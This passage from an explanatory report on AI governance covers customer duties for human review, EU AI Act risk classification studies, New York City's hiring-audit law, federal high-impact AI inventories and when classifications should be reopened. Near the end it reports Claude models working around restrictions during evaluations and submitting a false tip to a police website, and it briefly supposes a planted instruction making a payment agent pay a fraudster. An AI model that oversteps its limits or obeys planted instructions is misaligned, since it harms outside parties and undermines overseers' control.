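Both companies' policies require the customer to supply the human review. Anthropic also makes customers responsible for everything their agents do through tools, browsers and connected systems. If a planted instruction made D pay a fraudster, the insurer would be responsible under Anthropic's policy, even if the agent had acted on its own.

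The provider cannot easily check whether the customer is doing the review the policy requires. Suppose two insurers use Claude for B. One has 17 reviewers who check all 2,000 of the day's recommendations, and the other has five who approve 1,400 of them unread. Both send Claude the same kinds of file and receive the same kinds of advice, so Anthropic could not tell from the traffic that only the first insurer complies. The second could also write in its prompt that a handler carefully reviews every case.

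Other breaches are easier to find. C speaks directly to the caller, so a conversation in which it refuses to cover her operation is itself evidence that nobody reviewed the refusal. D falls in between, because the provider can see its request to send a payment but not whether the insurer's payment system holds the payment until a supervisor approves it. In its study of agents, Anthropic had the same difficulty measuring human involvement.

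The threshold for enforcement may matter because a provider that can rarely prove what happens in a customer's office needs some way to act on partial evidence. Rijo notes that Anthropic's 2025 policy let it act if it learned of a violation, while the new one lets it act if it suspects one. But a provider acting on suspicion could also cut off an insurer whose reviewers do excellent work that the provider can't see. Anthropic's new policy adds warnings to the possible penalties, and a warning would give the insurer a chance to produce its records. OpenAI lets customers appeal.

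Neither policy requires an ordinary business customer to register a high-risk use, measure how many errors its reviewers catch, or report the results. Neither gives a figure for how often customers comply. Microsoft's 450 reviews don't provide this information either, because they cover systems that Microsoft built and not how its customers later use them.

### The case for leaving the duty with customers

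The companies present this arrangement as a division of labour. Microsoft calls it shared responsibility, and since January 2026 it has published 20 documents explaining what it does to make particular products safe and what customers should do. OpenAI wants customers to have as much control as possible over how they use its tools, and says its rules do not replace the law or professional duties. It describes its policy as one part of a system that includes monitoring and tools for developers.

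There is a good practical argument for this. The insurer knows which customers a refusal could hurt and which laws apply. It hires the handlers, sets their quotas and can reverse a decision. To review the claims itself, a provider would need access to patients' medical files. It would also need about 17,000 people to do the job properly if 1,000 customers each had a system as busy as B.

The customer does not necessarily deserve all the blame when review fails. Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Terms Act as Liability Shield for Doling Out Legal Advice* reports that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic are protecting themselves from claims by shifting liability to users. Brenda Leong, who directs the AI division of the law firm ZwillGen, argues in the article that people have some responsibility to understand that a chatbot is not their lawyer or doctor. That is reasonable to expect of someone who chooses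 to consult a chatbot, but it does not help a patient whose insurer used B without her knowledge. The provider also earns money from every recommendation B makes, so it has little commercial reason to look hard for missing reviewers.

OpenAI used to review the applications developers built with its models. In October 2022 it stopped making developers wait for approval, and in November it stopped requiring them to register their applications, relying instead on automated and manual monitoring. OpenAI gave no reason in its change log, but reviewing every application would delay many harmless products.

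A provider could revive registration for high-risk uses only. Each year it could choose 100 registered customers at random and ask for the results of tests with planted errors, like the test proposed for B's handlers. The sample would show, to within about ten percentage points, the share of customers whose reviewers caught most errors. The insurer would not have to share any claim files. Customers would have to pay for the tests. Some would make them too easy, so the provider would need to specify how many errors to plant and how closely they should resemble real ones.

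## Wrong classifications and outdated ones

AI companies and most laws leave organisations to classify their own systems, and even a careful assessor can't always tell which class a system belongs in. In March 2023, while the EU was still negotiating the AI Act, the German initiative appliedAI tried to classify 106 business systems under the drafts. Its report, *AI Act: Risk Classification of AI Systems from a Practical Perspective* (2023), found that 18% were high-risk, 42% were low-risk and 40% were unclear, so the high-risk share could have been anywhere from 18% to 58%.

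The unclear cases in the appliedAI Institute's *Risk Classification Database* included systems for critical infrastructure, employment and law enforcement. Vague law was part of the problem, but the database's notes attribute some of the unclear results to missing details. The assessments also predate the exemptions in Article 6(3).

### How often people agree

The appliedAI Institute's larger 2026 study, *Risky Business or Safe Bets?*, covered 628 German AI start-ups under the final Act. Reviewers could not classify 69 of them, or 11%. One of these firms sells software that analyses lithium-ion batteries. The software could be high-risk if it performs a safety function, but reviewers couldn't tell from the public description whether it does. The drop from 40% to 11% doesn't show that the law became clearer, because the first study counted systems and the second counted firms. The second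 also ignored the Article 6(3) exemptions, which removed one source of doubt.

Of the 559 firms that the reviewers could place, 142 (25%) had at least one high-risk use. The appliedAI Institute contrasts this with the European Commission's 2021 estimate that 5% to 15% of AI applications would be high-risk. But the Commission estimated a share of applications, while the 25% is a share of firms, which had about four uses each. If each use had a 7% chance of being high-risk, independently of the others, about 25% of firms with four uses would have at least one. The Commission's estimate may therefore have been about right.

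People agree more on a system's class when its use is plainly on the law's list. In *Tailoring EU AI Act Requirements from a System's Documentation*, Siqueira de Cerqueira, Kemell and colleagues (2026) asked five AI ethics experts to classify two open-source systems. All five rated a tool that ranks CVs as high-risk. The second tool outlines organs in medical scans and predicts facts about the patient's body. Three experts rated it high-risk, one rated it prohibited and one could not tell. The researchers had picked this tool because its class was debatable, so the split doesn't show how often experts disagree in general.

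Employees without legal training have trouble with particular questions when classifying AI systems. In *Self-Service or Not?* (Schnitzer, Hoeving and Zillner, 2026), 67 employees of a large company classified AI systems with an online questionnaire. Twenty-one reported difficulty with specific questions, and nine of them named the one about whether EU product law requires an outside assessment. In earlier sessions with 11 other employees, several answered the questions about banned practices by imagining how somebody might misuse the system, although the questions were about its intended use. This often led to the wrong class. For the larger group, the study measured difficulty and confidence rather than accuracy, so it would not have detected employees who were confident but wrong.

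#### Measuring agreement at the insurer

The insurer could ask two assessors to classify the same 50 deployments separately. The share on which they agree can look better than it is. If each assessor puts 90% of deployments in the low tier at random, they will agree on 82% of them (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). A statistic called kappa corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

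If the assessors agree on 44 of the 50, or 88%, kappa is 0.06 / 0.18, or 0.33, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance. *From Legal Text to AI-specific Risk Sources* (2026) reports a kappa of 0.69 for four people who sorted 87 of the AI Act's requirements into three types, but sorting passages of law may be easier than sorting systems.

Two assessors can also agree and both be wrong. Their disagreements are still useful, because each one points to a missing fact or an unclear question on the form.

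### Language models as classifiers

Language models can classify hundreds of systems quickly. The appliedAI Institute had five models, including ChatGPT 4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, vote on how to classify each use. Two people then checked the results and changed those they thought were wrong. The table compares the models' vote with the final label for each firm.

| Final label | Models chose high-risk | Models chose transparency duties | Models chose low-risk |
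|---|---|---|---|
| High-risk (142 firms) | 142 | 0 | 0 |
| Transparency duties (147 firms) | 6 | 140 | 1 |
| Low-risk (270 firms) | 49 | 2 | 219 |

The models matched the final label for 501 firms (89.6%). They apparently missed no high-risk firm, but 55 of the 197 firms they rated high-risk (28%) belonged in a lower class.

The first result is weaker than it looks, because the reviewers saw the models' label before choosing their own. Readers in the British breast-screening experiment missed many of the cancers their software had not flagged. If these reviewers likewise accepted a wrong "low-risk" label, the study counted the models as correct.

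*AI Act Evaluation Benchmark* (Davvetas, Papademas and colleagues, 2026) avoided that problem by choosing the labels first. The researchers had one language model invent 339 systems, each meant to fit a given risk class, and asked a smaller model to classify them. The smaller model correctly classified 88% of the high-risk systems but only 29% of the minimal-risk ones, and it put most of the remaining minimal-risk systems one class too high. Some of the invented systems did not clearly fit their labels. One that manipulates social media to influence voters was labelled high-risk, although the researchers accept that it could be prohibited.

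Models can underrate risk. When five models rated cybersecurity risks, their scores averaged 1.66 points below those of human experts, according to *Evaluating the Reliability of Multiple Large Language Models in Risk Assessment* (2026). An insurer that used a model to screen deployments would need to check whether the model overrates or underrates risk in the insurer's own cases.

It would also need a sound answer key. Virgolin, Haszprunar and Regenold (2026) tested eight AI assistants on 110 questions about the AI Act in *Are LLM Assistants Regulatory Ready?* The best assistant got about 90% fully right. The question the assistants failed most often was whether a system that only structures information or removes duplicates is high-risk when it supports a use listed in Annex III. The key required a clear "no", and "not necessarily" counted as wrong in 45 of 48 judgments. But such a system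 is always high-risk if it profiles people, so "not necessarily" is arguably the better answer. Virgolin and colleagues acknowledge that the mark may partly reflect the question-writer's preference.

For now, a model is more useful as the second assessor than as the first. If a person classifies the deployment before seeing the model's answer, a disagreement gives the insurer a reason to look again. A person who sees the model's answer first may just repeat it, which would leave the insurer with only one independent opinion.

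### New York City's hiring law

New York City's Local Law 144, which took effect in July 2023, applies to certain automated tools for hiring and promotion, but employers largely decide for themselves whether it covers them. An employer that uses a covered tool must have it independently audited every year for race and gender bias, publish the results and post a notice with the job listing.

*Null Compliance* (2024) reports that 155 student investigators checked 391 employers and found 18 published audits and 13 notices. These numbers do not show how many employers broke the law, because an employer with no covered tool has nothing to publish. The law covers only tools that "substantially assist or replace" human discretion, and Consumer Reports' *New Research* says companies essentially decide for themselves whether theirs do. *New York Lawmakers Aim to Close Loopholes*, by the law firm Fisher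 Phillips, notes that the law does not apply to an employer as long as human managers play the predominant role in its decisions.

More audits appeared later. In *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) found 116 published by early November 2024, though they had considerable difficulty locating them. Those audits may overrepresent favourable results. The researchers whom Consumer Reports describes reasoned that employers were more likely to publish such results, since evidence of bias could attract lawsuits. A company's lawyers might advise that ignoring the law is less risky than publishing a bad audit.

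The city's checks did little to correct this. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller published an audit of the city department that enforces the law. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the Comptroller called enforcement "ineffective" and criticised inaccurate compliance reviews. According to the vendor blog post *NYC Local Law 144 Enforcement Is Ramping Up in 2026*, the department reviewed 32 companies and found one problem, while the state's auditors found at least 17.

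The department had also received only two complaints in two years. That count is a poor measure of how many applicants the tools harmed, because a rejected applicant may not know that software scored her. People who did try to complain could also be misdirected, since only three of the auditors' 12 test calls reached the right place. Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that the department has committed to adopting most of the audit's recommendations.

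The city government has a similar weakness in its own use of AI. Another state audit, described in Route Fifty's *State audit finds room for improvement in NYC’s AI governance* (2026), found that the city relies on its agencies to report which AI tools they use. An agency that doesn't recognise a tool as AI won't classify it.

### High-impact AI in the US government

US federal agencies also classify their own AI systems. The White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) set the rules in April 2025 in memorandum M-25-21, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI*. Agencies must apply minimum safeguards to "high-impact" AI. This category mainly covers AI whose output is a "principal basis" for decisions that significantly affect people's rights or safety, according to Mondaq's *OMB directs agencies to accelerate AI adoption and devise governance strategy*.

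The safeguards include an impact assessment, human oversight and a way for people to appeal. An agency can waive a safeguard but must publish the waiver and its justification, according to Hunton's *OMB issues revised policies on AI use and procurement by federal agencies*. An agency must stop or pause a high-impact system that doesn't meet the minimum requirements.

Agencies reported 3,611 uses of AI in 2025, up from 1,757 the year before, according to GovExec's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026). *The Federal AI Use Case Inventory*, a website that analyses the published data, counts 445 of them (12%) as high-impact and finds an appeal process for only 16 of those. Many agencies left the fields about safeguards blank, so some systems may have an unreported appeal process.

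FedScoop, a news site that covers government technology, reports that agencies differ substantially in how many high-impact uses they disclose. Some variation is reasonable, since an agency that awards benefits makes more decisions about individuals than one that studies the weather. But agencies also differ in the steps they take to decide what is high-impact. The inventory cannot show how much of the variation comes from the work agencies do and how much from how they interpret the rule.

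The term "principal basis" gives an agency much the same room for argument as New York's wording gives an employer. If the insurer were a federal agency, it could argue that B's advice is not the principal basis for a refusal because a handler reads the file and signs the letter. The European Commission's draft guidelines reject that reasoning for a system that recommends decisions.

An agency could plant wrong AI recommendations to test whether staff make up their own minds. If staff follow most of them, the recommendation is the principal basis for the decision, regardless of the job description. Rejecting nearly all of them would be evidence that staff decide for themselves.

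### Why errors lean towards the low tier

A confused assessor is about as likely to choose a tier that is too high as one that is too low, but an assessor who wants to launch a product has a reason to choose the low one. A 2021 study for the European Commission, which the appliedAI Institute cites, estimated that compliance for one high-risk product would cost a firm with 50 employees €216,000 to €319,000 in the first year. The start-ups in the German study had typically raised €1.4 million to €2.4 million in total, depending on their risk class. A high-risk label could therefore cost a typical firm 9% to 22% of the money it had raised.

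The team that picks the tier in a company usually pays for the extra checks, while customers bear most of the harm if the checks are skipped. Suppose a higher tier costs a team at an insurer $50,000 in testing, and the insurer re-checks a random 5% of low ratings. A self-interested team would choose the low tier unless the penalty for being caught was more than $1 million. The insurer is unlikely to penalize its own staff that heavily, so it would do better to pay for high-tier testing from a central budget. The team would still lose time to the testing, but it would no longer save money by choosing the low tier.

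### Ways to catch a wrong rating

Written reasons help most when they name the facts that decided the tier. If the reason is "C is in the middle tier because it transfers every caller who asks about a refused claim", a reviewer can phone C to check, and will know the rating is out of date if the transfers have stopped. A reason like "C is low-risk because it only answers questions" gives the reviewer little to check.

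The form can prevent some mistakes. The employees in Schnitzer and colleagues' study consulted definitions and examples far more than any other kind of help. Only 9% opened an expert's contact details, although the employees rated having an expert available very highly. The insurer should put examples beside each question and arrange for an expert to read the difficult answers without waiting for the team to ask.

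Registration lets outsiders compare similar systems and ask why one agency rated its system lower than another did. The federal inventory makes this possible, but if many fields are left blank, a register mainly shows which agencies have not answered. Someone therefore needs the power to send incomplete entries back.

Independent review helps only if the reviewer is thorough. New York's department was independent of the employers it checked but found one problem where the state's auditors found at least 17. The insurer should occasionally give its reviewers a few deployments it has deliberately misclassified and count how many they notice.

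#### Random re-checks

Reviewers usually concentrate on the high tier, so they don't see deployments wrongly rated low. Suppose the insurer has rated 160 deployments low and 16 of those ratings are wrong. If it re-checked 30 of the 160 at random, it would have more than a 95% chance of finding at least one mistake, but on average it would find three and miss the other 13. Whenever it finds a mistake, it should therefore examine similar deployments as well as correct that one.

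A random sample also lets the insurer estimate its error rate, which it cannot do from complaints. Even if a sample of 30 contained no wrong ratings, about one in ten of all ratings could still be wrong.

#### When facts are missing

An assessor often has to choose a tier without knowing everything that matters. The software that Siqueira de Cerqueira and colleagues tested searches a system's documents for up to 44 facts and uses them to assign a risk class. It could not find 38 of these facts for the CV tool or 39 for the scanning tool, but it still assigned each a class. Its output lists the missing facts, so a user who reads the whole result can see how little information the class is based on.

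The rule for handling unknown facts can change the share of cases classified as high-risk. If the appliedAI Institute had counted its 69 unclear firms as high-risk, that share would have been 34%, compared with 23% if it had counted them all as lower-risk.

Assigning a deployment a high tier by default when facts are missing gives the team a reason to find them, since that is the only way to get a lower tier. Canada's instruction to choose the lowest-scoring answer when the facts are unknown rewards the team for not asking.

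### The cost of classifying too high

Giving every deployment a high tier by default leaves less time to examine the dangerous ones. Suppose 20 of the insurer's deployments are dangerous and its specialists have 2,000 hours a year to examine them, or 100 hours each. If cautious assessors put another 40 deployments in the same tier, each gets about 33 hours, a third of what the dangerous ones would have had under a more accurate scheme.

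Rating a tool's risk too high also does harm that is harder to see. If a harmless tool waits six months for approval, nobody benefits from it in the meantime, and staff may start using an unapproved chatbot instead. If the appliedAI Institute's reviewers had not corrected the models, 49 low-risk firms would have been labelled high-risk. At the 2021 estimate, that would have cost them at least €10 million together in the first year, although many of them are probably smaller than the firm in the estimate.

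An assessor can compare the two mistakes directly. Let p be the chance that a deployment belongs in the high tier. The high tier is the better choice when:

p × cost of wrongly rating it low > (1 − p) × cost of wrongly rating it high

If a wrong low rating for B would cause $1 million in harm and a wrong high rating would waste $50,000 on tests, B should be in the high tier whenever the probability that it belongs there is above about 5%. For a tool that writes up meetings, a wrong low rating might cause only $50,000 in harm, so the probability would have to be above 50% to justify the high tier. The insurer should set a high default for tools that could seriously hurt someone and a lower one for the rest.

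The figures in this comparison will usually be guesses, and the team that supplies them may want a particular answer. The insurer can limit the team's influence by setting the cost of each mistake in advance for a whole class of tools, so that only p is left to argue about.

### What should reopen a classification

A correct classification can become wrong if the system changes and the classification isn't updated. The appliedAI Institute gives the example of shift-planning software, which may be low-risk if it uses expected customer numbers but can become high-risk if it uses employees' personal characteristics. A developer could make that change by adding one column of data.

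| Change | Example at the insurer | Why the tier may change |
|---|---|---|
| New model version | The supplier replaces the model behind B | B may make different mistakes, and handlers may find them harder to notice |
| New tool | A can now write to the claim record | A's error becomes part of the official file, where other systems may act on it |
| New permission | D's limit rises from $1,000 to $10,000 | Each wrong payment can be ten times larger |
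| New user group | C starts taking calls from hospitals | One wrong answer can affect many patients |
| New purpose | Managers use A's records to rank handlers | A now influences people's pay and careers |

A new model version usually calls for new tests before a new tier, because the harm B could do has not changed. The other four changes alter what an error could do or whom it could reach. Results from before the change may also have expired, as under Srivastava's method.

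The insurer can detect some of these changes automatically. Srivastava proposes an inventory of every action a system can cause, with a limit on each action that does not depend on the model's output. Software could compare that inventory with the system's actual settings every night and alert the risk team to any difference. This would reveal D's new limit and A's access to the claim record. It would not reveal that managers had begun ranking handlers, because A's settings would be the same, so somebody also has to ask users what they do with the output.

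Users can also gradually give a system more autonomy. Experienced users of Claude Code, for example, approve fewer actions individually. The insurer should record how much autonomy people actually give the system, because the level it approved at launch may no longer apply.

#### Changing the purpose under the AI Act

Under Article 25 of the EU's AI Act, a change can move legal duties from one company to another. A firm that did not build a system takes on the provider's duties if it:

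- puts its own name or trademark on a high-risk system that is already on the market
- substantially modifies a high-risk system that remains high-risk
- changes the purpose of another system so that it becomes high-risk

If the insurer bought A as a finished product and managers start using it to evaluate handlers' performance, the third case applies, because Annex III covers the evaluation of workers. Once the high-risk rules apply, the insurer would need the risk management, documentation and testing that the law requires of a provider, even though it did not build the system. The original supplier must cooperate and share information, unless it has clearly stated that its product must not be turned into a high-risk system.

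The rule is easy to overlook. One question in Virgolin and colleagues' test is about a gas-supply contractor that licenses an AI system, trains it further on local data and launches it under its own brand. The contractor must consider both a provider's duties and a deployer's. In 39 of 48 judgments, the AI assistants failed to identify both sets.

#### Changes approved in advance

Reopening the whole classification after every update would discourage useful improvements, including security fixes. The FDA deals with this in medical devices by letting a manufacturer submit a predetermined change control plan, which describes the changes it expects to make, how it will test them and what risks they could bring. If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application, but a change outside the plan may need one.

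The insurer could write a similar plan for B. It might allow the team to install a new version of the same model if the new version makes no serious error on 3,000 fresh claims and handlers still catch at least 80% of planted mistakes. Giving B the power to send letters would be outside the plan and would require the insurer to reconsider B's classification. The plan also needs a limit on how many changes the team can make before someone reviews their combined effect.

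### When a test reaches the real world

Putting a model evaluation in the lowest tier can be a mistake, even if it seems reasonable because no customer depends on the result. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) reports that Claude took unintended actions on real websites during evaluations and internal use. Some of these websites belonged to US government agencies. In most cases, Claude worked around a restriction when it should have stopped.

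In one case in July, Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip about unsolved murders to a Philadelphia police website. Fortune reported in October that the police had marked the tip as spam and called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable". Anthropic described the overall impact as minimal.

The impact could have been greater if an officer had acted on the tip. The word "evaluation" described why Anthropic was running the model, but what the model could affect depended on its internet connection. Anthropic has since suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations, which removes the danger but makes the tests less realistic.

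The insurer could make the same mistake with a test version of D. If the test version used invented claims but had a working connection to the bank, it could send real money. An assessor should therefore classify a test version by what it can reach, and give it the lowest tier only after somebody has confirmed that it cannot affect anything outside the test.

### When the rules go out of date

A classification scheme can also fall behind the technology it covers. From 2011, US bank regulators' main guidance on the risks of models was SR 11-7. Under guidance of this kind, regulators expect banks to validate a model before use, monitor it, compare its outputs with actual outcomes and document their decisions about changes.

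In April 2026 the regulators replaced SR 11-7. Srivastava reports that the third footnote of the new guidance excludes generative and agentic AI from its scope. A bank might use a statistical model to score loan applicants and a language model to read their applications and recommend whom to refuse. Either model can keep someone from getting a mortgage, but the guidance covers only the statistical one.

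One plausible defence of the exclusion is that traditional validation suits a model that turns fixed inputs into a number, and a bank that applied it to an agent might wrongly conclude that it had tested the agent properly. Another is that fair-lending law applies to the bank's decisions whichever tool it uses. But a bank that copied the guidance's scope into its own scheme would give its newest and least familiar systems the lightest checks. It could avoid this by classifying both the model and the agent by the harm a wrong refusal would cause, then choosing different tests for each.
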